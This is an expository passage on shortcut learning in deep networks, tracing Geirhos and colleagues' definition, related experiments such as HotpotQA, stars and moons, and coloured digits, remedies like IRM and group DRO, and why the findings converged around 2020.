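Minderer, Bachem and colleagues (2020), in *Automatic Shortcut Removal for Self-Supervised Representation Learning*, measured how much a shortcut can harm what a network learns. In their main example, a program rotates each picture by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees and the network has to predict the rotation. A watermark reveals the answer because its text turns with the picture. The researchers added a small arrow to CIFAR-10 pictures as a similar clue. After training a network on the rotation task, they used what it had learned to classify the objects in the pictures. Accuracy was 17.8 per cent with the arrow and 81.8 per cent without it.

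They then added a second network, the "lens", which alters each picture slightly to make the rotation task as hard as possible. Its training objective combines the two aims:

lens loss = −(loss on the rotation task) + λ × (squared change to the pixels)

A lower λ lets the lens change the picture more. Training with the lens raised accuracy on objects from 17.8 to 76.8 per cent, and from 19.3 to 73.5 per cent when the planted clue was a colour fringe. The method relies on the assumption that whatever a network learns first is also what an opponent can most easily remove. It worked on these planted clues, which were designed to be easy to learn.

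The other field is question answering. HotpotQA is a collection of 113,000 questions, each meant to require facts from two Wikipedia articles. One asks what title the IFFHS, a football statistics organisation, gave Kasper Schmeichel's father in 1992. A reader should first find out that the father is Peter Schmeichel, then look up his title. But a program can skip the first step by searching the ten articles supplied with the question for "IFFHS", "voted" and "1992", because only one article matches. Jiang and Bansal (2019), in *Avoiding Reasoning Shortcuts*, called this a "reasoning shortcut" and found such shortcuts in 26 of the 50 questions they sampled from the type that links two articles.

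Jiang and Bansal tested whether models used these shortcuts by adding altered copies of the article containing the answer. In the copies, a different person was voted the world's best defender, not goalkeeper, so the keywords led to two answers but only one was correct. Each copy replaced an irrelevant article, so models didn't have more to read. A standard model's share of exactly correct answers fell from 42.3 to 26.7 per cent, and the share for a model designed to read in two steps fell from 47.7 to 34.7 per cent. Training the standard model on altered articles as well raised its share on the harder test to 37.7 per cent.

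"Shortcut" meant something different in each field. The colour fringes that Doersch and colleagues described could work as a shortcut on any new photograph from a similar lens, so the network might never fail at its pretext task. The problem appears later, when someone tries to use the network to recognise objects. In HotpotQA, a model that takes a shortcut skips a step of reasoning, and it can fail at the same task when the supplied articles change. Geirhos and colleagues, who cite Minderer and colleagues, proposed a definition that does not mention pretext tasks or reasoning steps, so it can apply to any model that turns an input into an answer.

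### Four nested sets of rules

Geirhos and colleagues call whatever a model does to get from input to output its decision rule. They sort these rules into four sets, each inside the one before:

- A: all possible decision rules
- T: the rules in A that do well on the training data
- I: the rules in T that also do well on an i.i.d. test
- O: the rules in I that also do well on o.o.d. tests, which include the intended solution

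A rule in T but not in I has overfitted. A rule in I but not in O is a shortcut:

shortcuts = I \ O

In the cats and dogs example, A contains 2⁴ = 16 rules, because there are four kinds of picture and two possible answers for each. T and I both contain the four rules that fit the photographs, and O contains only the shape rule. However, two of the three shortcuts score 75 per cent on a balanced test, and the definition sets no score below which a rule fails.

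In the journal version, Geirhos and colleagues expanded the diagram of these sets to show three out-of-distribution tests instead of one, and the intended solution has to pass "all relevant" ones. They also marked the rules that each of two models can learn. Neither model can learn every rule, so one may learn a shortcut that the other cannot.

"Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks" also explains why O has to be defined by tests. People usually know what the intended solution should be able to do, but for complex problems they can rarely write it down. If they could write down a rule for recognising a cat, they would not need to train a network. Without such a rule, they have to use test pictures instead.

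### Stars and moons

Geirhos and colleagues illustrated the definition with an experiment on pictures that each contained a star or a moon. In the training pictures, stars were always in the top right or bottom left, and moons in the top left or bottom right. They used a three-layer, fully connected network, in which every unit receives every output of the previous layer, each with its own weight. The network did very well on new pictures that followed the same pattern, but its accuracy fell to random guessing when the objects appeared in other positions.

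At least three rules fit the training pictures. A model could tell stars from moons by shape, by position or by the number of white pixels, which was lower for moons because they were smaller. Answering "star" whenever there is a white pixel would fail even on the training pictures, since moons contain white pixels too.

Chance-level accuracy does not by itself show which rule the network used. If half the objects in the new test are in the other shape's corners, a network that follows position perfectly scores 50 per cent, and so does one that guesses. The individual answers distinguish them, and the article's figure shows the network sorting the pictures by position. Putting every object in the wrong corner would have shown this more clearly, because a position rule would have scored zero, as BERT nearly did on some of the HANS pairs.

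The position rule is very simple for a fully connected network, even though neither left and right nor top and bottom is enough to separate stars from moons. The network can give every pixel in the top right and bottom left quarters a weight of +1 and every other pixel a weight of −1, then add up the weights of the white pixels. If a star has 300 white pixels and a moon has 200, every star in the training set scores +300 and every moon −200. Counting white pixels also takes a single sum, with a weight of +1 everywhere, but the scores are closer together, at 300 and 200. Recognising a star by its outline anywhere in the picture takes more than one such sum. This may be why the network learned the position rule, although the experiment did not test this.

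In a footnote to the preprint, Geirhos and colleagues say that a convolutional network's design would have prevented it from taking this shortcut. A CNN looks for the same small patterns everywhere in the picture. If it then averages the results across the picture, it gives the same answer wherever the star is. But AlexNet and VGG-16 end in fully connected layers, which can treat a pattern in one corner differently from the same pattern in another. In both versions of the article, the box on inductive bias says only that convolutions make it "harder" for a model to use location. Doersch and colleagues' network was also convolutional, and it learned where a patch came from because the patch itself contained the colour fringes.

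Even a CNN that averages over the whole picture could add up the white pixels. It would then pass the test with moved objects while ignoring shape.

### Opportunities in the data and habits of learning

Geirhos and colleagues distinguish two sources of shortcuts. The first is a shortcut opportunity, a regularity in the data that lets a model solve the problem in an unintended way. Many such regularities come from ordinary facts about the world, such as cows standing on grass. In their example, a captioning system described a green hillside with no animals on it as a "herd of grazing sheep". Collecting more data of the same kind does not remove the regularity, as the camera-trap results had suggested.

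The other source of shortcuts is how a model combines features into a rule. Classifiers usually learn discriminatively, which means that training rewards them only for telling the classes apart. If skin texture alone separates elephants from cats in the training pictures, the classifier doesn't need to learn that elephants have trunks. A generative model, which learns to produce realistic pictures, has to represent the trunk as well. Geirhos and colleagues compare this with the blocking effect, in which an animal that has learned that a flash of light predicts food sometimes fails to learn that a new signal predicts it equally well.

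This distinction helps with texture, where the main fault is relying on the cue almost exclusively, rather than using it at all. Geirhos and colleagues add that human recognition is not always the standard to aim for, since in medicine one may want a system that does better than people.

A shortcut opportunity doesn't determine what a model learns. That also depends on the model's inductive bias, the assumptions that make some rules easier to learn than others. Geirhos and colleagues divide it into four parts:

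| Part | Example of its effect |
|---|---|
| Architecture | Convolutions make location harder to use |
| Training data | Repainted photographs make texture less useful |
| Loss function | Cross-entropy lets a network stop learning once a simple cue is enough |
| Optimisation | High learning rates favour simple patterns, low ones allow complex patterns and memorising |

The 2020 perspective compares a network's preference for easy rules with the "principle of least effort" in linguistics, speakers' tendency to save effort, for example by saying "plane" for "airplane". How easy a word is to say depends on the anatomy of the mouth and the speaker's earlier experience as well as the word's length. Similarly, one cannot tell from a dataset alone which cue will be easy for a network to learn. The journal version mentions evidence that networks favour features that a simple weighted sum can already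 extract before any training, which would fit the star-and-moon result.

### Morgan's Canon

The article introduces its warning about interpretation with a story about rats that navigated a maze by smelling the paint. Researchers at Oxford had seemed to find that the rats used small differences in colour, which was surprising because rats have poor colour vision. The rats' ability disappeared once the researchers controlled for smell. The psychologist Nicholas Rawlins told one of the article's authors about this in the early 1990s and confirmed it by e-mail in 2019. Unlike the tank legend, the story has a named witness, but there is no published experiment to go with it.

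The psychologist Lloyd Morgan had proposed that researchers should not explain an animal's behaviour by a higher mental process if a lower one explains it fairly. Geirhos and colleagues adapted this rule for machine learning, arguing that researchers should not credit a model with a high-level ability if shortcut learning can "adequately" explain its score. They objected to the assumption that a machine must work like a person if it performs like one. For example, a network may recognise objects as well as people do without using the objects' shapes.

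How the rule applies depends on the word "adequately". The overlap rule adequately explains BERT's near-zero scores on HANS because it predicts which answers will be wrong. The known cues in the hypotheses do not adequately explain the 70 per cent that models scored on the hard SNLI pairs, because a classifier using those cues had got every one of those pairs wrong. Geirhos and colleagues recommend running a deliberately limited model to find out how much a simple explanation can account for. BagNet and the hypothesis-only classifiers are examples of such models. They also say that networks can acquire high-level abilities, so their rule determines who has to provide evidence but leaves the result open.

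The simple explanations in the perspective and its companion essay sometimes go beyond the evidence. According to a figure in the journal version, the pneumonia network "looks at hospital token, not lung". Jacobsen, Geirhos and Michaelis wrote in *Shortcuts*, their 2020 essay for a wider audience in The Gradient, that the classifier "only looked at token types". But Zech and colleagues had reported that their networks could identify the hospital without the token, and they had not shown that the pneumonia model ignored the lungs.

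### What makes a good test, and the recommendations

Since an i.i.d. test cannot separate a shortcut from the intended solution, Geirhos and colleagues want o.o.d. tests to become standard. They compare the i.i.d. test to a multiple-choice exam, where a student who has memorised facts can do better than one who has understood the subject. Essay questions, like o.o.d. tests, require students to apply what they know to something new. A good o.o.d. test, in their view, has to meet at least three conditions:

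- The test data must clearly follow a different distribution from the training data.
- The test must have a well-defined intended solution.
- Most current models must struggle with it.

Researchers can check whether the two datasets differ in distribution by training a classifier to tell them apart. If the classifier does no better than chance, there is no sign of a shift. Torralba and Efros did much the same when they trained a classifier to predict which collection a picture came from.

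The requirement for an intended solution rules out testing a model on white noise, which has no right answer. It also creates a problem for cue-conflict images, one of the tests the article recommends. An image of a cat with elephant skin has an intended solution only if the designers have decided in advance that shape should determine the label. Niven and Kao's mirrored arguments, which the article also recommends, easily meet the requirement because negating the claim makes the other warrant correct.

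The requirement that models struggle is meant to save effort, because most conceivable o.o.d. tests would be uninteresting. It also means that tests have to change as models improve. The article's example is the Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of common sense. After language models began to do suspiciously well on it, researchers found that it contained more shortcut opportunities than its designers had realised. The Gradient essay calls for a "rolling benchmark" that would keep changing in this way. But keeping only the tests that most models fail is a good way to find faults and a poor way to estimate how common they are, because the results will show most models failing however well those models do on other kinds of new data.

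The preprint ends with four recommendations:

1. Treat many of deep learning's failures as connected through shortcut learning.
2. Be careful when interpreting results, especially before crediting a model with understanding.
3. Test on o.o.d. data as a rule, not as an exception.
4. Find out what makes a solution easy to learn.

The recommendation to test on o.o.d. data is the most practical of the four, and in the journal version Geirhos and colleagues call it their most important. In the recommendation about ease, they claim that deep networks "always learn the easiest possible solution". This is true by definition if "easiest" means whatever the network learns, so the claim is informative only if ease is measured separately. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (2023) does this by distinguishing how well a feature predicts the label from how available it is to the network. Changing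 the availability of features in realistic pictures changed which ones vision models relied on, and models sometimes relied on a feature more than its predictive value justified. The paper also found that this bias was stronger in deeper networks.

The preprint offered its advice "until the problem is solved", but the journal version says that overcoming shortcut learning entirely may be impossible. The journal version also adds a fifth recommendation, to ask whether a task should be solved at all. For example, a network may find a shortcut that predicts credit scores from sensitive personal characteristics, and the network's high accuracy can make a questionable task look reasonable.

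### One rule, two intentions

Lending is another example of how much the definition depends on what a model's user wants. Cyber Valley's *Sometimes too convenient*, an article about the research, describes a bank's algorithm that uses an applicant's zip code to predict whether they will repay a loan. If the bank wants only to predict repayment among current applicants, and zip codes do predict it, the rule does what the bank intended. The same rule is a shortcut if the bank wants to judge each applicant's own ability to repay, and it will give the wrong prediction for a reliable applicant from a poor district.

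As with the cats and dogs, designers could have used the same star-and-moon pictures for another aim. If they had wanted a network that reports which diagonal an object is on, position would have been the intended solution and shape the shortcut. According to the Gradient essay, there was "no reason to expect" a preference for shape, because both rules were valid solutions under the training conditions.

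Designers of self-supervised systems often do not know the final task, so they cannot say which features it will need. Minderer and colleagues point out that any supposed shortcut could be needed for some later task. A watermark, for example, is useless for recognising dogs but essential for detecting watermarks. They therefore trained their network on both altered and unaltered pictures and kept what it learned from each.

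Whether a network has taken a shortcut depends on what its designers wanted it to learn. Once they have said that they want it to recognise shapes, it is a matter of fact whether it does so. The word "error" works the same way, because it has no meaning until somebody has said what the right answer is.

The choice of test affects the verdict even when the intention is fixed. Geirhos and colleagues tested their network only on moved objects, but they note that changing the sizes at random would defeat a rule that counts white pixels. Here is how the three rules would do if the intention is to recognise shapes:

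| Rule | I.i.d. test | Objects moved | Objects resized | Moved and resized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | passes | passes | passes | passes |
| White pixels | passes | passes | fails | fails |
| Position | passes | fails | passes | fails |

Someone who only moved the objects would conclude that counting pixels was not a shortcut, and someone who only resized them would conclude that using position was not one. Tests on real photographs can miss shortcuts in the same way. *What do neural networks learn in image classification* (2023) reports that shortcuts based on spatial frequencies, the fine and coarse patterns in an image, can carry over to o.o.d. test sets.

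The journal version's phrase "all relevant o.o.d. test sets" partly solves this problem, but someone still has to decide which tests are relevant. If the designers don't expect small stars, they may leave out the resized pictures, and the pixel-counting rule then qualifies as a solution. A rule falls outside O if it fails even one relevant test, so passing a single test doesn't show that a model's rule is in O.

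However, failing an o.o.d. test doesn't show why the model failed. A network may use shape as intended but misclassify a star that is partly hidden. It passes the i.i.d. test and fails an o.o.d. test, so under the definition it has learned a shortcut, even though it doesn't depend on any unintended cue. The article's examples all involve such a cue, so the intended definition is probably narrower than the one in its diagram of sets.

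### Later attempts at a formula

*Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) noted that people generally used "shortcut", "spurious correlation" and "Clever Hans" informally, and built a formal definition on the one by Geirhos and colleagues. But *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) says that the field still has no unified formal definition.

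One approach is to specify the conditions of use from the start. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) splits the input into a core part and a spurious part, and compares the training distribution with the deployment distribution. If the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks in training, but carries none in deployment, then a model that relies on the spurious part has learned a shortcut. This definition settles which out-of-distribution test matters, but it requires the designers to know how the model will be used.

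The formula fits the hospital data. When the signs of pneumonia on an X-ray are ambiguous, knowing the hospital still helps to guess the label, but it stops helping if the model is used in hospitals with equal rates of the disease. The formula doesn't cover the stars and moons, the standard illustration of a shortcut. Shape completely determines the label in those pictures, so position adds no information once the shape is known and isn't spurious in the sense the formula requires.

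*When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) gives a definition that does cover it, for robots that follow instructions in words. Suppose a robot in training heard "pick up the cup" only when the tablecloth was red, and "open the drawer" only when it was blue. The intended policy depends on the instruction and the relevant objects, while a shortcut policy depends on the tablecloth's color instead of the instruction. The definition requires only that the instruction and the irrelevant cue, here the color, are statistically related in training, as shape and position are in the star-and-moon pictures.

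To test a robot, the researchers cross the pairs, for example by asking for the cup when the tablecloth is blue. They report a success rate and a separate "shortcut rate", the percentage of all crossed trials in which the robot attempts the task paired with the cue. In this example, going to the drawer counts as a shortcut, but dropping the cup counts only as a failure.

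## Why the findings were brought together between 2018 and 2020

Geirhos and colleagues released their definition of a shortcut two years after the first papers on annotation artifacts. The table gives the month each main work first appeared, usually as a preprint. One of them, *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), introduced Waterbirds, a test that puts birds in front of unusual backgrounds.

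| Date | Work | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| March 2018 | Gururangan and colleagues | Annotation artifacts in two language datasets |
| May 2018 | Poliak and colleagues | Hypothesis-only models on ten datasets |
| July 2018 | Beery and colleagues | Camera traps at new locations |
| July 2018 | Zech and colleagues | Pneumonia detection at new hospitals |
| November 2018 | Geirhos and colleagues | Texture and shape |
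| November 2018 | Jacobsen and colleagues | Excessive invariance |
| February 2019 | McCoy and colleagues | The word-overlap rule |
| May 2019 | Ilyas and colleagues | Patterns too faint to see |
| July 2019 | Arjovsky and colleagues | Invariant risk minimization |
| July 2019 | Niven and Kao | Cues in an argument task |
| November 2019 | *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* | Waterbirds |
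| April 2020 | Geirhos and colleagues | "Shortcut learning", preprint |
| November 2020 | Geirhos and colleagues | "Shortcut learning", journal version |

Geirhos and colleagues said they wrote the perspective because networks scored well but failed in strange ways, and because society was coming to depend on them. Other explanations, such as a common type of experiment, the authors' backgrounds and new mathematical tools, are inferences from what people published and when.

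### High scores and strange failures

By 2020, networks had matched or beaten people at recognising objects and at playing Go, poker and StarCraft. Yet changing the background of a picture could make a network's answer wrong, and a network could write a plausible caption without using the picture. Geirhos and colleagues asked how to reconcile these facts. Their preprint opens with a comparison to Newton's law of gravitation, which gave a single explanation for the tides, the planets' orbits and falling objects. They left this comparison out of the journal version.

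Their essay in The Gradient uses pigeons to make the same point. Researchers had trained four pigeons to detect breast cancer in images. One pigeon was right 85 per cent of the time, and the four together reached 99 per cent, which rivals expert radiologists. Nobody concluded that pigeons would replace radiologists, but people expect much more of a network with the same score.

High scores prompted some of the experiments. Zech and colleagues tested a copy of CheXNet at other hospitals within a year of the claim that the original model matched radiologists. Niven and Kao investigated BERT because it had done almost as well as untrained people on the argument task.

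But the puzzle was several years old by then. Geirhos and colleagues cite a 2015 paper for human-level object recognition and a 2013 paper for errors caused by invisible changes. The essay in The Gradient suggests that researchers were slow to respond because benchmarks strongly encouraged them to invent algorithms that beat the record, and gave them much less reason to study the algorithms or the benchmarks themselves. This explanation is plausible, but the essay supports it only with a short history of ImageNet. Also, some of the findings did not start with a suspiciously good score. For example, nobody had claimed that camera-trap classifiers were as good as people in new places.

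### The same experiment in several fields

By 2019, researchers in several fields were running much the same experiment. They trained a model in the usual way, removed or reversed a cue, and measured how far its accuracy fell. Niven and Kao reversed the cue words by negating claims, while Jacobsen and colleagues removed a planted pixel. Beery and colleagues ran a less controlled version by testing at new camera locations, which changed many cues at once.

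Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2020), in *HypoNLI*, built such a test for natural language inference. They searched the hypotheses for short phrases that usually go with one label. In SNLI, for example, 96.4 per cent of hypotheses containing "in this picture" are entailments. They called a test pair easy if all its telltale phrases pointed to the correct label, and hard if they all pointed to a wrong one. The weakest and the strongest of their six models had these accuracies on SNLI:

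| Model | Full test set | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| InferSent | 84.5 | 97.2 | 58.9 |
| RoBERTa | 91.7 | 98.9 | 75.8 |

The hard pairs from Liu and colleagues are a stricter test than those from Gururangan and colleagues, on which RoBERTa scored 82.7 per cent. Gururangan and colleagues kept every pair that a hypothesis-only classifier got wrong, including pairs that gave it few clues. In the hard pairs from Liu and colleagues, the phrases point to the wrong label.

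Changing a cue and measuring the drop in accuracy works as a test for both language models and image classifiers, which makes it easier to see them as having the same fault. This shared experiment does not explain why the findings were brought together in 2020, because Pfungst, and later Torralba and Efros, had run versions of it long before. The difference by 2020 was that more fields had results of this kind.

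### The cost of failure

Geirhos and colleagues wrote that understanding the limits of deep learning had become "an urgent necessity" because of its growing effect on society, citing self-driving cars, job applications and cancer screening. One of their examples was a hiring tool that favoured men after Amazon trained it on the company's past decisions. Removing applicants' names did not help, because the tool could infer gender from other details, such as the name of a women's college. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had scrapped the tool.

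Authors often stress the social importance of their subject in an introduction, so this statement alone is weak evidence. Only two of the preprint's 143 references, the CheXNet paper and the one by Zech and colleagues, are medical papers. For the journal version, the authors moved the discussion of fairness to the supplementary information, along with the surveys of vision, language and agents, but they added their recommendation to ask whether a task should be solved at all. Concern about harm probably made the article seem more urgent, but it had little visible effect on which findings they brought together.

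### Seven authors

The perspective has seven authors, all of whom had worked on at least one of two papers from November 2018. Geirhos, Michaelis, Bethge, Wichmann and Brendel worked on the texture paper, and Jacobsen, Zemel and Bethge worked on the paper on excessive invariance. Brendel and Bethge had also built BagNet. The team therefore had three results of its own to connect: networks that preferred texture, networks that could manage with small patches, and networks that ignored most of a picture.

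According to the statement of author contributions, Geirhos and Michaelis started the project, and Geirhos led it with support from Michaelis and Jacobsen. Bethge and Brendel "reshaped the initial thrust", though the statement does not describe the original idea. Jacobsen ran the star-and-moon experiment. The journal version adds that Wichmann contributed the connection to cognitive science and neuroscience.

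Several of the authors had trained in more than one field. According to their biographies in The Gradient, Geirhos had a bachelor's degree in cognitive science and a master's in computer science. One of his doctoral advisers, Bethge, worked on computational vision and neuroscience. Michaelis had moved from stimulating neurons with lasers to studying artificial networks. Jacobsen had been a researcher in Tübingen, where five of the other authors worked, before he joined Zemel in Toronto.

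The same seven people also presented the idea to vision scientists in *Unintended cue learning* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020), an abstract for that year's meeting of the Vision Sciences Society. The title uses the term experimental psychologists already had for an animal solving a task with the wrong cue. In the abstract, they retell the story of the rats that smelled the paint and ask whether the unexpected failures of networks have the same cause. They were collecting this material at least five months before the preprint, since Rawlins confirmed the rat story by e-mail on 12 November 2019.

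This explains much about the article's form, such as its use of Morgan's Canon and its many examples from vision. Geirhos and colleagues say that their selection is "biased towards Computer Vision". It explains less about language and medicine, because the contributions statement lists nobody who supplied expertise in either. The authors relied on other people's published work for those fields.

### Two general methods

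Arjovsky and colleagues had proposed a mathematical treatment of the problem nine months before the preprint. Researchers usually shuffle data from different sources together, which hides how a correlation varies from one source to another. Their method, invariant risk minimization (IRM), keeps the sources apart as separate "environments", such as hospitals, countries or camera locations.

The method splits a model into a representation Φ, which turns a picture into features, and a classifier w, which turns the features into an answer. If Rᵉ is the average loss in environment e, IRM looks for the Φ and w that solve this problem:

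minimise the sum of Rᵉ(w ∘ Φ) over all training environments, provided that w is the best classifier for Φ in every one of them

Suppose that 80 per cent of cows stand on grass in one country and 90 per cent in another, and that in each country camels are as common as cows and stand on sand as often as cows stand on grass. The probability that a picture with a green background shows a cow is then 0.8 in the first country and 0.9 in the second. Under the usual loss functions, the best classifier that uses only the background outputs exactly this probability, so no such classifier is best in both countries, though one that uses the animal's shape can be.

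The condition is hard to enforce directly, because checking it means solving a separate optimisation problem for each environment. The practical version fixes w at the number 1 and adds a penalty:

minimise the sum over environments of Rᵉ(Φ) + λ × [slope of Rᵉ(w × Φ) at w = 1]²

The slope is zero when making the model's outputs slightly larger or smaller would not reduce the loss in that environment. A larger λ gives this requirement more weight.

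Arjovsky and colleagues tested IRM on coloured pictures of handwritten digits. The task was to tell the digits 0 to 4 from 5 to 9. They flipped a quarter of the labels, so a model that read every digit correctly would score 75 per cent. Colour agreed with the label in 80 per cent of pictures in one training environment, 90 per cent in the other, and only 10 per cent in the test environment.

| Training method | Accuracy in training environments | Accuracy in test environment |
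|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4 | 17.1 |
| IRM | 70.8 | 66.9 |
| Ordinary training on greyscale pictures | 73.5 | 73.0 |

In this experiment, the wrong rule would have scored higher on an i.i.d. test. A model that uses only colour scores 85 per cent on average in the training environments, ten percentage points more than one that reads every digit correctly.

Waterbirds deals with the same problem in photographs. The training set shows most waterbirds against water and most landbirds against land. Two kinds of bird and two kinds of background make four groups. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* proposed a method, group distributionally robust optimisation (group DRO), that concentrates on whichever group the model handles worst:

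minimise the highest average loss in any group

The matching score is worst-group accuracy, which separates the two rules that tied at 95 per cent in the cats and dogs example. The setting rule gets every outdoor cat and indoor dog wrong, so its worst-group accuracy is zero, while a shape rule that errs on 5 per cent of each group scores 95 per cent. The paper applied the method to CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, and to MultiNLI, so one formula now covered pictures and language.

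IRM and group DRO both need training examples in which the shortcut fails, and someone has to sort the data into environments or groups. In the star-and-moon pictures, position predicts the label perfectly, so IRM would have no basis for rejecting it, and group DRO would have no mismatched examples to learn from. Arjovsky and colleagues also could not extend their guarantee for linear models to nonlinear ones such as deep networks.

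These tools do not seem to have prompted the perspective. Geirhos and colleagues cited IRM as a promising line of research but used none of its mathematics in their definition, and neither version of the article cites the Waterbirds paper. IRM looks more like a separate attempt to bring the findings together. Arjovsky and colleagues had gathered much of the same evidence by July 2019, but they called the problem "spurious correlations". They cited the camera-trap study, the texture paper, BagNet, the work on dataset bias, and a 2014 paper on how to tell whether a music-recognition system is a "horse" like Hans.

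### What the reference list shows

The preprint's reference list shows what had become available by 2020. Of the 143 references, 26 date from before 2010, 42 from 2010 to 2017, and 75 from 2018 to 2020. Nearly a third, 47, carry the date 2019. Sorting them by field takes some judgement, because many papers belong to more than one:

| Field | References |
|---|---|
| Vision | 46 |
| General machine learning | 33 |
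| Psychology, education and linguistics | 24 |
| Language processing | 16 |
| Agents | 9 |
| Fairness | 9 |
| Medicine | 2 |
| Other | 4 |

Articles on deep learning tend to cite recent work, so the share of references from 2018 to 2020 would be more meaningful if compared with the share of recent work in a similar article from, say, 2015. The language references are stronger evidence. About twelve of the sixteen date from 2018 or 2019, including the papers by Gururangan, Poliak, McCoy, and Niven and Kao. A version of this article written in 2017 could not have cited those twelve, or the camera-trap, pneumonia and texture studies.

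The best explanation for the timing is therefore that enough new cases had accumulated. Researchers had been puzzled by high scores since at least 2015, and the basic experiment was much older, but in two years they had produced similar-looking results in language, wildlife, medicine and vision. The authors' backgrounds explain why this group saw the resemblance and described it in terms from animal psychology. These explanations are inferred from dates and publications, and they don't rule out that another group would have done the same a year later.

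### Competing names

In March 2020, a month before the preprint, language researchers had not agreed on a name for the bias in natural language inference. Liu and colleagues listed "annotation artifacts", "statistical irregularities" and "partial-input heuristics" as names for one phenomenon, then chose a fourth, "hypothesis-only bias". The groups knew one another's work despite using different names, but a medical imaging researcher who searched for "confounding variables" would have been unlikely to find any of it.

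"Clever Hans" was already a possible general name. Lapuschkin and colleagues had used it for image classifiers and other systems in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors* (2019), and Kavumba and colleagues for language models in *When Choosing Plausible Alternatives, Clever Hans Can Be Clever* (2019). The perspective cites both papers.

Geirhos and colleagues called research on shortcut learning "still fragmented into various communities" and hoped to start a movement to replace i.i.d. tests. They kept that description in the journal version seven months later. By then, the term had begun to spread, since DeGrave and colleagues had adopted it for COVID-19 scans.

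The term "shortcut learning" joined the older names without replacing them. In *Clever Hans Effect Found in Automatic Detection of Alzheimer's Disease through Speech* (2024), one short passage uses "Clever Hans effect", "spurious correlations" and "shortcut". The same passage mistakenly describes the thought experiment about cows and camels as a network that Arjovsky and colleagues had trained. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* has three names in its title and adds a fourth, Clever Hans behaviour, which it says fits its definition of a shortcut.

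The title of an April 2026 paper, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans or Group-Distributional non-robustness and how to fix them*, contains four related terms. The paper's introduction gives some of them slightly different meanings. A spurious correlation is a pattern in the data, shortcut learning occurs when a model exploits simple features of this kind, and a Clever Hans predictor is the resulting model. Other authors use the terms more loosely, which makes the distinction less useful. For example, Zech and colleagues described the results of their pneumonia study in terms of confounding variables, Geirhos and colleagues made the study a leading example of shortcut learning, and the 2026 paper lists it under Clever Hans predictors.

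## Whether shortcut learning is one problem

The survival of so many names raises the question of whether they cover one problem or several. Geirhos and colleagues recommended treating many of deep learning's failures as connected, but they did not set out the reasoning step by step. It amounts to three claims:

1. In each failure, a model follows a rule that passes an i.i.d. test and fails a shifted one.
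2. In each, the training data allowed several such rules, and the model learned an easier one than its designers intended.
3. Failures with a common cause benefit from a common name and common remedies.

Annotation artifacts, hospital cues, texture, adversarial examples and biased hiring data are a good test of these claims because they look so different.

### Passing one test and failing another

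The sentence-pair and X-ray cases fit the pattern well. BERT failed on HANS, and the pneumonia model trained on pooled hospital data did worse at a new hospital system. Texture bias also fits if the shifted test uses sketches rather than cue-conflict images, which have no correct label.

Adversarial examples fit the idea of shortcut learning less well. HANS is the same test for every model, but an attacker searches for whatever change makes one particular model fail. Such an attack can succeed even if the model doesn't rely on any unintended cue, as with the "adversarial bugs" that come from blind spots in a single network. The best argument for still counting adversarial examples as shortcut learning is that many attacks on one network also fool others, so they must exploit something the networks share. That argument covers the predictive patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found, but not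 the bugs.

Biased hiring data is the hardest case, because the labels are recruiters' past decisions. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply for jobs, and 50 of each are suitable. Recruiters accept all the suitable men but only 20 of the suitable women, and nobody else.

| Rule | Agrees on men | Agrees on women | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept every suitable applicant | 100 | 70 | 170 of 200 |
| Accept suitable men only | 100 | 80 | 180 of 200 |

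The unfair rule scores 90 per cent and the fair one 85. Testing on applicants from another city would not expose the unfair rule either, if the same recruiters judged those applicants. A defender of the claim can say that the company wanted good employees, not copies of old decisions, and that it could have tested the tool on pairs of CVs that differ only in signs of gender, a test the tool would fail. But the change between training and that test is in who decides the right answer. The labels themselves are at fault here, whereas the SNLI labels were mostly right and the models learned the wrong way to predict them.

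### When the unintended rule scores higher

The hiring example is also a problem for the claim about easy rules. A model with no preference for easy rules would still learn to reject women, because doing so raises its score. The same is true of the hospital data, where a model can raise its AUC by recognising the hospital with more pneumonia, and of the coloured digits that Arjovsky and colleagues used, where using colour alone scores higher than reading every digit correctly. In the star-and-moon pictures, by contrast, shape and position predict the label equally well, so the score cannot explain why the network learned position.

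D'Amour, Heller and colleagues make much the same distinction in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), released in the same month as the journal version of the perspective. They call a failure structural if the rule that scores best on the training distribution is wrong for the intended use. They attribute a failure to underspecification if training can return many models with equally good i.i.d. scores, some of which behave badly outside that distribution. They place shortcut learning between the two.

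Better optimisation makes a structural failure worse, because a more accurate model relies more heavily on the hospital or the applicant's gender. If the shortcut and the intended rule are tied, though, any change that slightly favours the intended rule could be enough to fix the problem.

In both the structural failures and the ties, the i.i.d. score never favoured the intended rule strongly enough for the model to learn it. One could defend the single name on this weaker ground, but it describes a weakness of the test that all these projects relied on and doesn't explain why a model learned one rule and not another.

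### What random seeds reveal

A number called the random seed fixes the random choices made in training a network, such as its starting weights and the order of the examples. Researchers who train the same network with several seeds usually get nearly the same i.i.d. score, so they treat the results as interchangeable.

D'Amour and colleagues trained 50 copies of ResNet-50 on ImageNet that differed only in their random seeds. They then gave the copies a stress test, a set of inputs designed to probe a specific behaviour. The standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on normal ImageNet pictures and 2.4 on pixelated ones. They found a similar spread in language models. The correlation between BERT's answers about occupations and the real gender balance of those jobs ranged from 0.3 to 0.7, depending on the seed.

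This differs from finding a shortcut, because nobody identified a cue that the worse copies used on pixelated pictures and the better ones did not. The experiment shows that a copy's i.i.d. score did not determine its behaviour on these pictures, which depended on chance.

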